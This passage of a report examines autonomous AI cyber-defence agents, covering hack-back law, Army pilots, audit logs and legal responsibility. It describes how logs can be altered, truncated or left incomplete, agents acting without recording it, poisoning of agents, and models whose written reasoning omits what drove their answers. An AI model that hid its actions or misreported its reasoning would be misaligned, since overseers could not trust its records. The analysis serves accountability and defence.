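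***p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C***

Dividing both sides by *p* × *C* gives *H* ÷ *C* > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*. With 9 real alarms for every 100 false ones, the right side is about 11. A response must therefore prevent more than about 11 times as much harm when it is right as it causes when it is wrong.

Isolating an office computer passes easily. If a mistake wastes 15 minutes of work and catching an intruder early saves 40 hours of repairs, the ratio of benefit to harm is 160. Suppose that wrongly disconnecting the hospital's records server causes 100 points of harm, while stopping a real attack there prevents 500. (The 500 must be what remains after subtracting the harm of the outage, because the ward loses its records even if the agent is right.) The ratio is only 5, so the agent should leave the server connected.

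Better evidence can change the answer. For the records server, *p* must exceed 100 ÷ 600, or about 17 per cent. Suppose the agent also checks for a sign that appears in 80 per cent of real attacks and 2 per cent of false alarms. About 7.2 of the day's real alarms and 2 of its false ones would show the sign, so *p* would rise to 78 per cent for those alarms. The agent could then isolate the server if it saw the sign and call the analyst if it didn't.

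A response that fails the test is hard to defend, but one that passes may still be wrong, because the sum leaves out several moral limits. It adds everybody's harm together, so enough hours of saved office work could outweigh an injured patient. It also doesn't account for who bears the risk. The force chose to run the agent and benefits from it, while a stranger whose computer the agent disables had no say and gains nothing. Many people also think it is worse to harm an innocent person than to fail to prevent an equal harm, but the sum gives both the same weight. Finally, it compares a response only with doing nothing, although blocking an address might stop the same theft without cutting off a ward.

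### Why hitting back is harder

Before isolating a machine, an agent mainly needs to establish whether an attack is happening. Before hitting back, it must also identify the right target. Attackers often work through computers they have taken over, so the machine receiving the stolen shipping records might belong to a dental clinic in a neutral country. Suppose the second check has raised the probability of a real attack to 78 per cent, and three in ten real attacks come directly from the attacker's own machine. The probability that hitting back would reach the attacker's machine is then about 23 per cent.

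Disabling the clinic's server might interrupt the theft, but the intruder could move to another machine while the clinic lost its appointments. An intruder who knew the agent counterattacks could even route the attack through a hospital so that the agent would damage the hospital.

Attribution means establishing who is responsible for an attack, and finding the machine is only part of it. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, explains that a state is responsible for what its own bodies do, such as its army or intelligence service, and for hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is generally not responsible for patriotic hackers acting on their own. Network traffic rarely shows who gave the instructions, and without that evidence an agent might rely on a stereotype. Margulies warns that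 software given analyses of likely culprits may blame a country such as Iran too readily, and then respond against the wrong state.

### Another state's sovereignty

International law does not prevent a state from using autonomous software whose effects stay within its own territory, according to *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force, Self-Defence* (Haataja, 2024), a paper published by the Australian Army. A firewall that blocks foreign traffic is therefore lawful, but disabling a computer abroad may breach the other state's sovereignty, meaning its authority over its own territory.

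States disagree about when a cyber operation breaches a state's sovereignty. France's position suggests that any unauthorised entry into its systems is a breach. New Zealand says that some intrusions are not, even if they have effects on its territory. Britain does not recognise a separate rule on sovereignty, so it would object only to an operation that used force or coerced the state. If the agent switched off the clinic's server for an hour, whether that was lawful could depend on which of these countries the clinic was in. Schmitt regards sovereignty as a binding rule and thinks that at least physical damage and permanent loss of function breach it.

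Merely tracing an attack is easier to justify. Haataja thinks few states would object if the software only gathered intelligence about who was responsible, because international law generally permits spying. But according to Schmitt, entering a foreign computer to collect evidence against a criminal breaches sovereignty even if it causes no damage, since only the local state may enforce the law there. The same commands could be lawful for gathering intelligence but unlawful for collecting criminal evidence, so someone has to decide the purpose before the software starts.

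### Three legal grounds

A state that breaches another's sovereignty may still have a legal justification. The most relevant justifications for autonomous software are countermeasures, necessity and self-defence. They matter most before an armed conflict begins and for countries that take no part in one.

| Ground | What the software would have to establish | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Countermeasures | A particular state is responsible for a breach of international law; the response aims to end the breach or obtain reparation; its harm is in proportion to the injury | When a state may act without warning |
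| Necessity | An essential interest is in grave and imminent danger; there is no other way to protect it; the response won't seriously harm another state's essential interests | Which interests are essential, and how grave the danger must be |
| Self-defence | The attack is serious enough to be an "armed attack"; who is behind it; force is needed, and no more of it than will end the attack | Where the threshold lies, and whether groups acting for no state can cross it |

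Countermeasures can cover the widest range of targets. They are otherwise unlawful acts that aim to make another state comply with the law. They don't have to affect the computer that launched the attack, but they may not serve as punishment. The injured state should normally call on the other state to stop, and it should also announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. If this duty were absolute, it would rule out automatic hack-back. Schmitt reports that the states that have addressed the issue reject a duty to warn if a warning would let the target prepare or would reveal a secret capability. Software could apply that exception only if somebody had decided beforehand which attacks were urgent enough to answer without warning.

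A state could plead necessity even if its software cannot identify the attacker, because the plea does not require another state to be responsible. Necessity can even justify a response that affects an uninvolved country. But the danger has to be extreme, and the software would need to assess the interest at stake as well as the machine under attack. An attack on a power station's website, for instance, might not endanger the electricity supply.

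Only self-defence permits force, so it has the highest threshold. Haataja examines self-defence using an imaginary program called Chaos, which protects a state's government systems and critical infrastructure. When blocking fails to stop an attack, Chaos traces the source and disrupts the computers there. Before using force, it would have to attribute the attack to a state, both factually and legally, and measure the resulting destruction, injury and death. It would also have to establish that neither blocking nor peaceful means such as negotiation could end the attack.

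The case for automatic force is weaker still before an attack has happened. Suppose Chaos finds foreign malware that could open a dam's floodgates. It would have to assess whether the other state meant to use the malware, perhaps from relations between the two governments. Chaos could also delete the malware, which would make it hard to argue that force was necessary.

The theft from the logistics network fits none of the three grounds. The law doesn't allow countermeasures against the neutral country, because that country isn't responsible for what an intruder did with the clinic's server. It might allow them if the country had failed in a duty to stop the misuse. Losing shipping records is hardly a grave danger to an essential interest, and it is not an armed attack. The agent can also stop the traffic by blocking the address. Defending its own network well removes much of the justification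 for striking back, and gives an analyst the ten minutes needed to review the evidence.

### How much room for error?

Haataja, Schmitt and Margulies agree that existing law applies to autonomous software, but they disagree about the main difficulty. Haataja doubts that designers can code some of the necessary judgements, because deciding that a cyber operation is an armed attack is partly a political act. He accepts that automatic self-defence could be lawful in principle if a state authorised the software to make these assessments and it could make them correctly. Schmitt argues that autonomy creates "dilemmas of fact, not law" because it makes the software's behaviour harder to foresee but doesn't change the rules.

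Their disagreement matters when the software makes a mistake. Suppose state A takes a countermeasure against state B, and the software also permanently disables computers in state C. In Schmitt's view, A has breached C's sovereignty even if it reasonably believed this wouldn't happen, because otherwise C would bear the loss without reparation. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts agreed that states take countermeasures at their own risk, but would excuse a reasonable factual mistake about the need for self-defence. A minority would have excused reasonable mistakes in countermeasures too.

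Margulies is more concerned that strict rules favour whoever attacks first. He would give a victim that has taken feasible precautions a "margin of appreciation", meaning some leeway in how strongly it responds. A state could test in advance which attacks its blocking measures can't stop, then let software respond at once if such an attack hit its power grid. A phishing email, by contrast, would leave time to warn staff and search the network. The victim could also add up a series of small attacks and respond with somewhat more force than their total.

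His main precedent is a dispute over air travel. France refused to let an American airline switch to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris, and the United States threatened to stop all Air France flights from Paris to Los Angeles. A tribunal ruled in 1978 that the threat was not clearly disproportionate, because proportionality can only be judged approximately. This supports some leeway for officials, but much less for automatic software. France could respond to the threat by agreeing to let the flights continue until the tribunal ruled, whereas an automatic hack-back does its damage before anyone can give way.

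The leeway also concerns the strength of the response, so it doesn't clearly excuse hitting the wrong country. Margulies says that force used in self-defence is unlawful if it spills over into a third country's networks, and he presents part of his duty of care as a proposal for how the law should develop. It seems fair to give a victim some leeway against the state that attacked it, but if the software damages the clinic, the state that chose to use the software should pay for the damage.

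Margulies prefers countermeasures that the victim can reverse. Flooding a server with traffic usually qualifies, because the server recovers when the flood stops. But a flood has no built-in time limit, so a designer would have to add one. Some effects may also last even after the flood stops, such as the losses of investors who couldn't sell their shares.

### Panoptic Junction and Project Griffin

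The US Army is moving from software that detects attacks to software that responds to them. Its detection system, Panoptic Junction, studies how a computer system is built and uses intelligence about threats to decide which weaknesses to monitor. Tests began in April 2024, according to SC Media's *New Army Cyber Command AI tool shows promise in bolstering Pentagon network*. FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) reported that Army Cyber Command then expanded the tests into a 12-month pilot on working systems.

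The prototype detected malicious activity with a success rate of 87 per cent. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, later gave a similar figure of about 90 per cent. Neither figure comes with a false-alarm rate. On the invented network, a detector that caught 90 per cent of attacks but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless events would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

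Project Griffin is meant to supply the responses. Its planned software, the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON), would take in data from the Army's network sensors and act through existing security tools, such as Microsoft Defender. ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* reports that in October 2026 the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot, with awards totaling $2.6 million. According to MeriTalk, Pugh said the awards cover the "take action" part of the project, in which the software would act within limits set by a human operator or together with one.

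IRON's commands are to cover seven functions, ranging from temporary firewall blocks to repairing software flaws, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*. Both examples are defence inside the Army's own network. Administrators must be able to set and audit the confidence required for each level of response. They must also have an "undo" function, a complete record of every action, and a "kill switch" that stops pending actions at the higher levels within seconds. These are requirements for a product, so they don't show how it will behave.

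Requiring more confidence for more harmful responses fits the rule derived above, but only if the software's confidence estimate is adjusted for how rare attacks are. The undo function and the kill switch cannot reverse harm done during an outage, such as a patient missing a dose.

Officials' main argument for letting such systems act on their own is speed. In April 2026 the Army invited 14 technology executives to work through an imagined Indo-Pacific crisis in which an enemy used AI to attack Army networks faster than people could respond (Army account in EIN Presswire, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*). Brian Hermann, who manages cyber programmes at the Defense Information Systems Agency, wants to automate 75 to 80 per cent of defenders' daily work so that they can concentrate on harder cases.

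The argument from speed is strongest in a mass attack, because a larger share of alarms are then real. If 1,000 of the invented network's 100,000 daily events were hostile, the same detector would raise 900 real alarms and 99 false ones. With about 90 per cent of alarms real, even isolating the records server would pass the test. But an enemy could trick the agent into disconnecting most of the network by sending harmless traffic that looked hostile. A shield that limits how many machines may be offline at once would reduce this danger.

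Officials raise similar concerns. Hermann told MeriTalk in June 2026 that the Defense Department was not yet ready to let AI make defensive decisions on its own at scale. He said the department first had to learn how to trust and accredit those decisions, and how to keep adversaries from hijacking the software or "poisoning" it with corrupted data. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, warned that vulnerable agents would give attackers more to attack, and called the Hugging Face breach a "reality check". Pugh acknowledged that legal and policy questions remain unresolved, but said that fear should not keep the Army from using the technology, because its adversaries would use it anyway.

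That is a good reason to develop the software, but it doesn't settle which responses the software should control. Hermann suggests starting with rules that the AI proposes and people approve, then letting some proposals take effect immediately. The Army could take that step separately for each of Griffin's functions. Temporary firewall blocks are a sensible place to start because they expire by themselves. Software repairs should wait longer, since a faulty repair may stop a program that a hospital or a vehicle needs.

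## How can records show what happened and who is responsible?

An audit record can show what an agent observed, which rules it applied, who gave it permission and what it then did, as long as systems other than the agent write parts of the record. It cannot show what the approver understood, and it shows much less about why a language model chose one action over another. Nor does it settle who is responsible, because moral blame, criminal guilt and a state's liability depend on different facts.

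### A record of one isolation

When the agent on the invented network relied on an out-of-date map and isolated a name server, the hospital's wards lost access to patients' drug charts. To find out why, an investigator would need a record like this:

| Part of the record | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 03:12:04: signature of known malware on the name server; raw data saved | Sensor |
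| Versions | Agent 3.2; isolation rule 5; a copy of the map as it stood, with this server last checked 12 days earlier | Agent |
| Options considered | Isolate the server; block the outside address; call the analyst | Agent |
| Facts applied | Infected: yes. Medical: no | Agent |
| Monitor's verdict | Allowed under isolation rule 5 | Runtime monitor |
| Approval | Commander's standing permission to isolate non-medical machines for up to 15 minutes | Authorisation server |
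| Action | 03:12:09: disconnected the server. 03:27:09: reconnected it | Network switch |
| Effects | 03:14:30: ward terminals cannot find the records server | Hospital's monitoring system |

The investigator can see from this that the agent and the monitor both followed the rule, and that the map was wrong. The investigator can then ask why the technician who rerouted the wards did not update the map, and who decided that a 12-day-old check was recent enough. The record must include a copy of the map from that night. If it only linked to the current map, since corrected, the agent would seem to have isolated a machine that the map listed as medical at the time.

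*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises guidance that calls for similar fields, and for software to write each entry when the event happens instead of reconstructing it at the end of a task. For a language-model agent, the record also needs to include everything the model received as input. Running the model again can't replace this record, because the model may give a different answer.

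### Who writes the record?

An agent's own log is weak evidence that a person approved something. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email. The firm's agent sends a document to a press address after a user confirms in the agent's chat window, but this confirmation shows only that somebody clicked under the user's account. The firm's policy requires a separate authorisation server to issue an approval naming the recipient and the document, and the server's log contains no such approval. If that log is complete, this one email disproves the claim that every email met the policy.

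Zhao argues that people can check a claim about an agent only if the claim specifies the policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records. One proven exception contradicts a claim about all of an agent's actions. Supporting such a claim is harder because the evidence must cover every action, so a single lost log may make it impossible to decide whether the claim is true.

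Army Cyber Command's statement that a person is in the loop for all its agents' work is too vague to check in this way. A checkable version might be that before every isolation in October, a named person had approved isolating that type of machine for that length of time. The network switches' logs would then have to show no other isolations.

Even a genuine approval doesn't show that the analyst understood the case. The record can at least include how long the analyst looked at the case and which evidence they opened. An approval given two seconds after the alarm should be treated as very weak evidence of understanding, because people tend to accept automated recommendations without checking them (automation bias).

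### How chained hashes reveal changes

People who fear blame for an outage may want to alter the record afterwards. Chained hashes make this detectable. A hash is a fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data, and with a good method it is practically impossible to find different data with the same fingerprint. In a chain, each hash also covers the one before it:

*hₙ* = H(*hₙ₋₁*, *n*, recordₙ)

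Here H is the hash function and *n* is the record's position, so a missing record leaves a gap in the numbering. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, uses this kind of chain.

Real hashes are very long numbers, but a toy version works similarly. Suppose each record is a single digit. Its hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 10, adding the digit and dividing by 97. For the first record, the previous hash is 0.

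| Original record | Original hash | Hash if somebody changes the 8 to a 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 58 | 57 |
| 3 | 1 | 88 |

The last hash changes from 1 to 88, although the last record is the same. Anyone who kept the original hash can tell that something earlier has changed.

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a hash chain against five kinds of tampering, including changing, deleting and swapping entries. The check detected all 500 attempts. This confirms that the program worked, but the simulated attacker did not have the secret key used to compute each hash. An administrator with the key could alter a record and recompute every later hash, and the chain would still pass the check.

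Cutting off the end of a log is even easier. The first 80 records of a 100-record chain are also a valid chain, so checking the chain won't reveal that the last 20 were deleted. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes this weakness in a system for biosecurity screening, recommends storing the latest hash and the number of records separately from the log. If the administrator must give both to an outsider every day, only records made since the last handover can be changed or deleted without detection.

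No chain can reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the agent isolates a machine and writes nothing, its log is identical to one in which it left the machine alone, so no test of the log can distinguish the two cases. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident log, expressly excludes completeness from its goals. A chain also preserves any false entries written to it, just as it preserves true ones.

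The remedy is a second record kept by a different system. *Hearsay* (2026) proposes this for the program that surrounds a language model and normally records what the model does. A separate process logs every request to the model and every reply, and investigators compare its log with the program's. Entries missing from the program's log are omissions, and entries found only there were invented or altered. On the invented network, the switches could provide the second record. If the agent's log lists 14 isolations and the switches' records list 15, one is missing from the agent's log.

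When an offensive agent runs on an enemy's machines, the attacker's gateway may record only the agent's first step. The best evidence of what happened in the port attack might be in the port's own logs, which the port has little reason to share with its attacker.

### Does a model's stated reasoning explain its actions?

When software follows a fixed rule, a record of the facts and the rule mostly explains what it did. For example, the agent isolated the name server because "infected" was yes and "medical" was no. A language model may write several paragraphs of reasoning before it acts, but that text sometimes omits what caused the action.

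In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. In the other cases, an investigator would have read reasoning that omitted the hint that changed the answer.

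*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews more favourable evidence from 2025, in which stated reasoning tended to be faithful when a model needed it to do the task. A model can copy a hinted answer without writing anything down, but it may need written steps to trace an intruder through 20 log files. The same review cites a 2026 finding that models sometimes keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. Faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, as *Lie to Me* (2026) also notes, so Chen's percentages can't be applied to a military agent.

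*Position* (2026) describes how an investigator can test a model's stated reason by changing the factor it cited as decisive and running the model again. If the agent wrote that it isolated the name server because of the malware signature, the investigator could remove the signature from the saved input and run the model 20 times. If the model still isolated the server in 19 of those runs, the signature was probably not the deciding factor. If it stopped isolating the server, the explanation would be more credible. The test shows how the model tends to behave, but it doesn't show what happened inside the model that night.

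The agent's written reasoning is still worth keeping. If the agent wrote "a ward may depend on this server" just before isolating the server, the investigator has an important lead. But an official report should present the reasoning as something the agent wrote, not as the established cause of what it did.

### Can a secret operation be accountable?

Covert operations are harder to audit because the people behind them want to leave as little evidence as possible. Raymond and colleagues list controls for hiding a weapon's makers, including encryption and code that deletes itself from memory. Both can also deprive an outside investigator of evidence. Raymond and colleagues argue that attackers who are hard to identify still have the same moral duty to limit harm.

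They also point out that very precise targeting controls can give clues to a weapon's origin. An attacker who wants to stay anonymous therefore has a reason to make a weapon less discriminating. This is a strong argument against treating concealment as just another safeguard.

A force can hide an operation from the enemy without hiding it from everyone. It can keep a full, sealed record at home and publish only the record's hash, which makes later changes detectable without revealing the contents, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains. If the force published one hash at the same time every day, even when there had been no attack, the timing would reveal nothing. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts its entries and can disclose them one at a time, so a force could open the record of a single attack without exposing its other operations.

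A court can later use the seal to confirm that nobody has altered the record, but only if it receives the record. Someone outside the chain of command therefore needs the power to demand it. The force also has to keep the record's contents long enough. With *aiAuthZ*, an operator can erase old contents while the chain of records remains valid, so a force could later prove that it had made a decision but not what the decision was about. The International Criminal Court (ICC) has no time limit for prosecuting war crimes, so there is reason to keep records of attacks for decades.

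In the United States, the records might be read by an inspector general, an official who investigates a department from within. The defence secretary can stop an investigation that needs sensitive operational plans, but must explain the decision to Congress. Legislators can also demand information themselves, though the law professor Ashley Deeks argues in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (2020) that autonomy makes this harder at every stage.

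Before an operation, legislators may not know that a tool exists or understand how it works. The US Congress struggled for months to see the classified policy on approving offensive cyber operations. Once software is exchanging attacks with an adversary, there is no time to consult anyone. Afterwards, reporters have no war zone to visit, and experts have to explain the technical record to legislators. Even insiders can make mistakes when explaining these systems. In 2013 the US intelligence chief disclosed that officials had unintentionally misdescribed a surveillance programme to the court supervising it, partly because different parts of the National Security Agency understood the technology differently.

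American law, as Deeks described it in 2020, required the military to report certain risky cyber operations to congressional committees within 48 hours. These reports help with later scrutiny, but two states could escalate a conflict in much less time than that. Deeks therefore suggests that legislatures decide beforehand which adversaries and effects are acceptable, and require hard stops on escalation. She also proposes that a commission of experts with security clearances examine how the government used such tools and publish an unclassified report.

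This is a good approach because the rules for autonomous software have to exist before it runs, so a committee can examine them in advance. It can rarely do that with a commander's decision in battle. Deeks adds that diplomats and civilian lawyers could help write the rules, so autonomy might give them more influence than they have now.

The weak point is that the overseers may not stay independent. One of Deeks's models for the commission is the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general and enough members of that board to leave it without a quorum. Domestic oversight also does little for foreign victims. The ferry companies in the port example could not ask Congress to open a sealed record, or even find out that one existed.

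### The responsibility gap

Suppose the records are complete and show that everyone followed the rules, but the agent still cut off a hospital ward. It may then seem that nobody is to blame. Andreas Matthias raised this problem for machines that learn in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). The core of the argument is:

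1. It is fair to blame people only for what they could foresee and control.
2. Nobody can foresee or control some of the things an autonomous system does.
3. It is therefore unfair to blame anybody for those things.

Sparrow considers blaming the developer, the commander or the machine. The developer may have warned that the system could choose wrongly. The commander did not choose the particular target, and punishing a machine is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow adds that a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths it causes, and concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

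The first premise is too strict if it requires foreseeing the exact event. A man who drives with worn brakes can't know whom he will hit, but he is to blame if he hits someone because he could foresee that he might. Similarly, a developer who knows that an agent relies on maps that go out of date can foresee that it will sometimes disconnect the wrong machine. The developer has a duty to test for such mistakes and warn the users. Once warned, the commander takes on part of the responsibility, but the developer is still responsible for a flaw that could easily have been fixed.

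People can control a system's limits, which the second premise leaves out. A commander may be unable to predict an agent's next command, but can decide which machines it can reach, how long it runs and whether anyone monitors it. If nobody can set such limits, releasing the agent is itself reckless. The state has duties too, because it decides whether to buy the system, how much to spend on testing and how many analysts to employ.

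This narrows the gap but does not close it. A technician forgets to update a map, an engineer allows checks to be a month old, and a commander approves the rule without asking about name servers. Each mistake is small and understandable, but together they leave nurses without their patients' drug charts. It would be unfair to blame one person for the whole outcome, and each person's share of the blame seems too small for the harm.

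Some harm will also occur even if everyone takes reasonable care. This supports Sparrow's conclusion only if it is always wrong to use a weapon that may kill without anyone being to blame. Artillery shells occasionally malfunction through nobody's fault, and few people consider artillery unethical for that reason. Sparrow could reply that a shell, unlike the software, doesn't select its target, but this difference matters only if the software's selection means the people who set its limits are no longer responsible, which his critics dispute.

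### Guilt, command and state responsibility

The law separates several questions that arguments about the gap often combine:

| Kind of responsibility | Who bears it | What somebody has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Any person involved | The person did wrong or took an unreasonable risk, and could have acted differently |
| Criminal guilt for a war crime | The person who committed it | The person did the forbidden act with the required intent or knowledge |
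| Command responsibility | A superior | A subordinate committed a crime, and the superior knew or should have known but failed to act |
| State responsibility | The state | The state's armed forces or other bodies broke an international obligation |

*Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) examines how the International Criminal Court might deal with an autonomous cyber attack on a civilian target. The court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, normally requires intent and knowledge. A soldier who knowingly sends an agent to attack a clinic is guilty, and one who had no reason to expect the attack is not. The case is harder when a soldier suspected that the agent might attack a clinic but launched it anyway, because this may be reckless, and recklessness does not normally meet the statute's standard.

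Jain argues that the problem is smaller in practice because judges have to infer intent from conduct. If someone stabs a person in the stomach, a court can infer an intention to kill. In the case against the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda, ICC judges asked whether a reasonable person could have believed that the people attacked were fighters. Prosecutors could similarly use the agent's test results, its known limits and the precautions taken to show what the soldier must have known. Audit records would provide much of this evidence.

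This covers only the worst cases. "Must have known" is a much stricter test than "should have known", and the accused can still rebut the inference. Jain thinks the cases most likely to reach the ICC will be among these, since the court concentrates on the gravest crimes.

Suppose tests show that an agent chooses a civilian machine in 5 per cent of its attacks. A commander who launches one attack is unlikely to hit a civilian machine, but one who launches 100 is almost certain to hit at least one (a 99.4 per cent chance, or 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, if the mistakes are independent). It would still be odd to conclude that the commander intended to attack civilians, because every air force knows that some of its bombs will miss. But if the agent's mistakes were easy to reduce, launching the attacks without reducing them could breach the duty of precautions without being a war crime.

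Prosecutors also have to prove who launched the attack. They must do so beyond reasonable doubt, which, Jain explains, requires ruling out reasonable alternatives, not complete certainty. A sealed approval record might name the person, but the state that holds it may refuse to hand it over. Jain suspects it could be harder to bring members of powerful states' armed forces to trial than to convict them.

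Command responsibility usually doesn't solve the problem of intent. Under the Rome Statute, it can be enough that a military commander should have known about a crime, but a subordinate must have committed it, and software can't commit a crime. If the operator lacked the necessary intent, there is usually no crime for which the commander could be responsible. The rule is more useful if operators deliberately misuse an agent and their commander ignores records that show it.

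For the remaining cases, Jain would hold the warring party responsible. A negligent attack can break the rule of distinction if the mistake was unreasonable, even if nobody identifies the person who made it. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners misidentified the building. According to Jain, a review committee considered the bombing a breach but did not think criminal charges against the pilots or senior commanders were appropriate, because the mistake came from failings in the targeting process. The United States later paid $4.5 million for the people killed and injured and $28 million for the damaged building.

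Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that AI makes such objective standards more important because nobody may be able to reconstruct an intention behind what a system did. A state is responsible for its armed forces even when they exceed their orders. Marques thinks it should also answer for the foreseeable results of using a poorly tested system, including those an adversary caused by corrupting the system's data in a well-known way.

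His argument mainly concerns the rules on when states may use force, which focus on effects. IHL makes more allowance for honest mistakes. If the planners of the port attack reasonably relied on a map that turned out to be wrong, they may have broken no rule, and the ferry companies may have no claim to compensation.

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons without proof that any person was at fault. This would be fairer to victims, who can seldom prove fault because the attacker holds most of the records. It would also remove one advantage states gain from keeping poor records. As long as compensation depends on fault, a tribunal could achieve something similar by presuming fault whenever a state cannot produce records it should have kept.

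## What should be shown before a system is put into use?

Before a military force uses an autonomous cyber agent, it should show that it can do so lawfully in the conditions it expects. It should also show how often the agent is likely to break its limits. Lawyers assess lawfulness in a weapons review, but they depend on engineers for evidence about the agent's behaviour. That evidence can come from mathematical proofs, simulations and trials. If these all rely on the same mistaken record, such as an out-of-date map of the network, they can together support a false conclusion.

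### The duty to review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider the normal or expected uses and don't have to foresee every misuse. They can reject a weapon that nobody could use lawfully, or approve a weapon with conditions on its use. Conditions are especially important for cyber weapons, since the same software may be lawful to use against an isolated radar but unlawful to use on a network that serves a hospital.

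*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, sets out what reviewers need to establish about autonomous weapons. People must be able to foresee a weapon's effects, limit them as the law requires, and trace them afterwards to whoever is responsible. If nobody can sufficiently foresee the effects, using the weapon would most likely be unlawful. A language-model agent whose next command nobody can predict might still pass review if its permissions keep the effects of every possible command within lawful limits.

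Each state reviews its own weapons, and its conclusion does not bind other states. Few states have publicly reviewed cyber tools, so outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are.

### Which cyber tools count as weapons?

The protocol doesn't define "weapon". A common approach is to review software if its designers or users intend it to carry out an attack, so the dispute over the word "attack" also affects which tools lawyers examine. A program that suspends a military service for an hour needs a review under France's reading, but may not under Israel's unless somebody expects physical damage to follow.

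On the invented logistics network, the agent's power to isolate the force's own machines is not a weapon under either reading, even though it could hurt patients. Its power to send commands to outside machines might be. Because one new permission could turn an existing agent into a weapon, it makes more sense to review a particular combination of model, tools and permissions than a language model by itself.

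A 2011 US Air Force instruction avoided part of this problem by requiring legal reviews of cyber capabilities as well as weapons. It covered software intended to disrupt, degrade or destroy an adversary's systems or data, but not software that only provides access for collecting data. This rule is better than one that depends on the meaning of "attack", because it includes reversible disruption. The exemption for access tools is harder to justify for an autonomous agent, whose search for data could crash machines.

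*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a wider definition of autonomous weapons that treats the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right, alongside the drone that delivers the strike. The same reasoning would cover a program that chooses targets for a separate cyber weapon. Lawyers who reviewed only the cyber weapon would miss the software that chooses its targets.

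### States outside the protocol

The United States, Israel and India are not parties to the protocol, and lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 is also customary law. The ICRC argues that every state must in effect check its weapons because every state must ensure respect for IHL. This argument is persuasive in practice, since a state can hardly avoid using indiscriminate weapons if it never examines them. But it leaves states more choice than Article 36 does about when to hold a review and what to include.

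The United States has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, before the protocol existed. Its current policy requires a legal review when the Defense Department acquires a cyber weapon, but the department's law of war manual says that not all cyber capabilities are weapons. The Lieber Institute's panel report points out that capabilities that are not weapons may not get the same review. A policy is also easier to change than a treaty, because a government can rewrite it on its own.

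### Nine steps, applied to the port

In their chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's volume, Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland adapt the ICRC's guide to weapons reviews for autonomous software. Their method has nine steps, applied here to the hypothetical tool that disables a port's military scheduling server for six hours.

| Step | What reviewers examine | At the port |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Design | Code, reliability, safeguards and degree of autonomy | Does the tool stop if it loses contact? |
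| 2. Expected use | Targets, surroundings and users | Will forces use it on networks shared with civilians? |
| 3. Need for a review | Whether it is a new weapon, means or method | Does a six-hour loss of service count as an attack? |
| 4. Specific bans | Treaties and custom on particular weapons | Probably none applies |
| 5. General bans | Indiscriminate effects and unnecessary suffering | Can people direct it at one server and contain it? |
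| 6. Gaps in the law | Principles of humanity and the public conscience | Needed only if no existing rule covers the tool |
| 7. Other international law | Neutrality and human rights | Does it pass through computers in a neutral state? |
| 8. Domestic law | National limits and authorisation | Who may approve its use? |
| 9. Decision | Approval, rejection or conditions | Must a person be able to stop it throughout? |

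Most of the legal work comes after step 2, but mistakes in the first two steps affect all the others. If engineers wrongly report that the tool cannot copy itself, the lawyers may apply the law correctly but to an inaccurate description of the weapon.

A system's expected use can also change even if its software doesn't. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026. According to the doctrine, a person starts each action in current systems. It also describes future systems in which AI would start actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If commanders later let a tool start attacks while people monitored it, a review that assumed a person would start each attack would no longer cover that use.

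Passing the review doesn't make every attack lawful either. Reviewers can approve the port tool because people can direct it at a single server, but the commander still has to decide whether using it on a given night would cause excessive harm to the ferries' passengers.

### What AI adds to the review

Dustin Lewis, a legal researcher at Harvard, lists 16 further elements for reviews of weapons that use AI. Several cover whether the state can attribute the software's conduct to someone, what its users intend and know, and who makes the value judgements. Others cover operation, such as monitoring, deactivation, safety features, maintenance and dependence on other systems. The rest deal mostly with how the software reaches its results.

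"Reconstructability" means that investigators can work out afterwards what led to a decision. Reviewers can test it by giving investigators the records of a staged mistake and asking them to find the cause. If the investigators fail because the records are incomplete, the force can improve the record-keeping before anyone is hurt.

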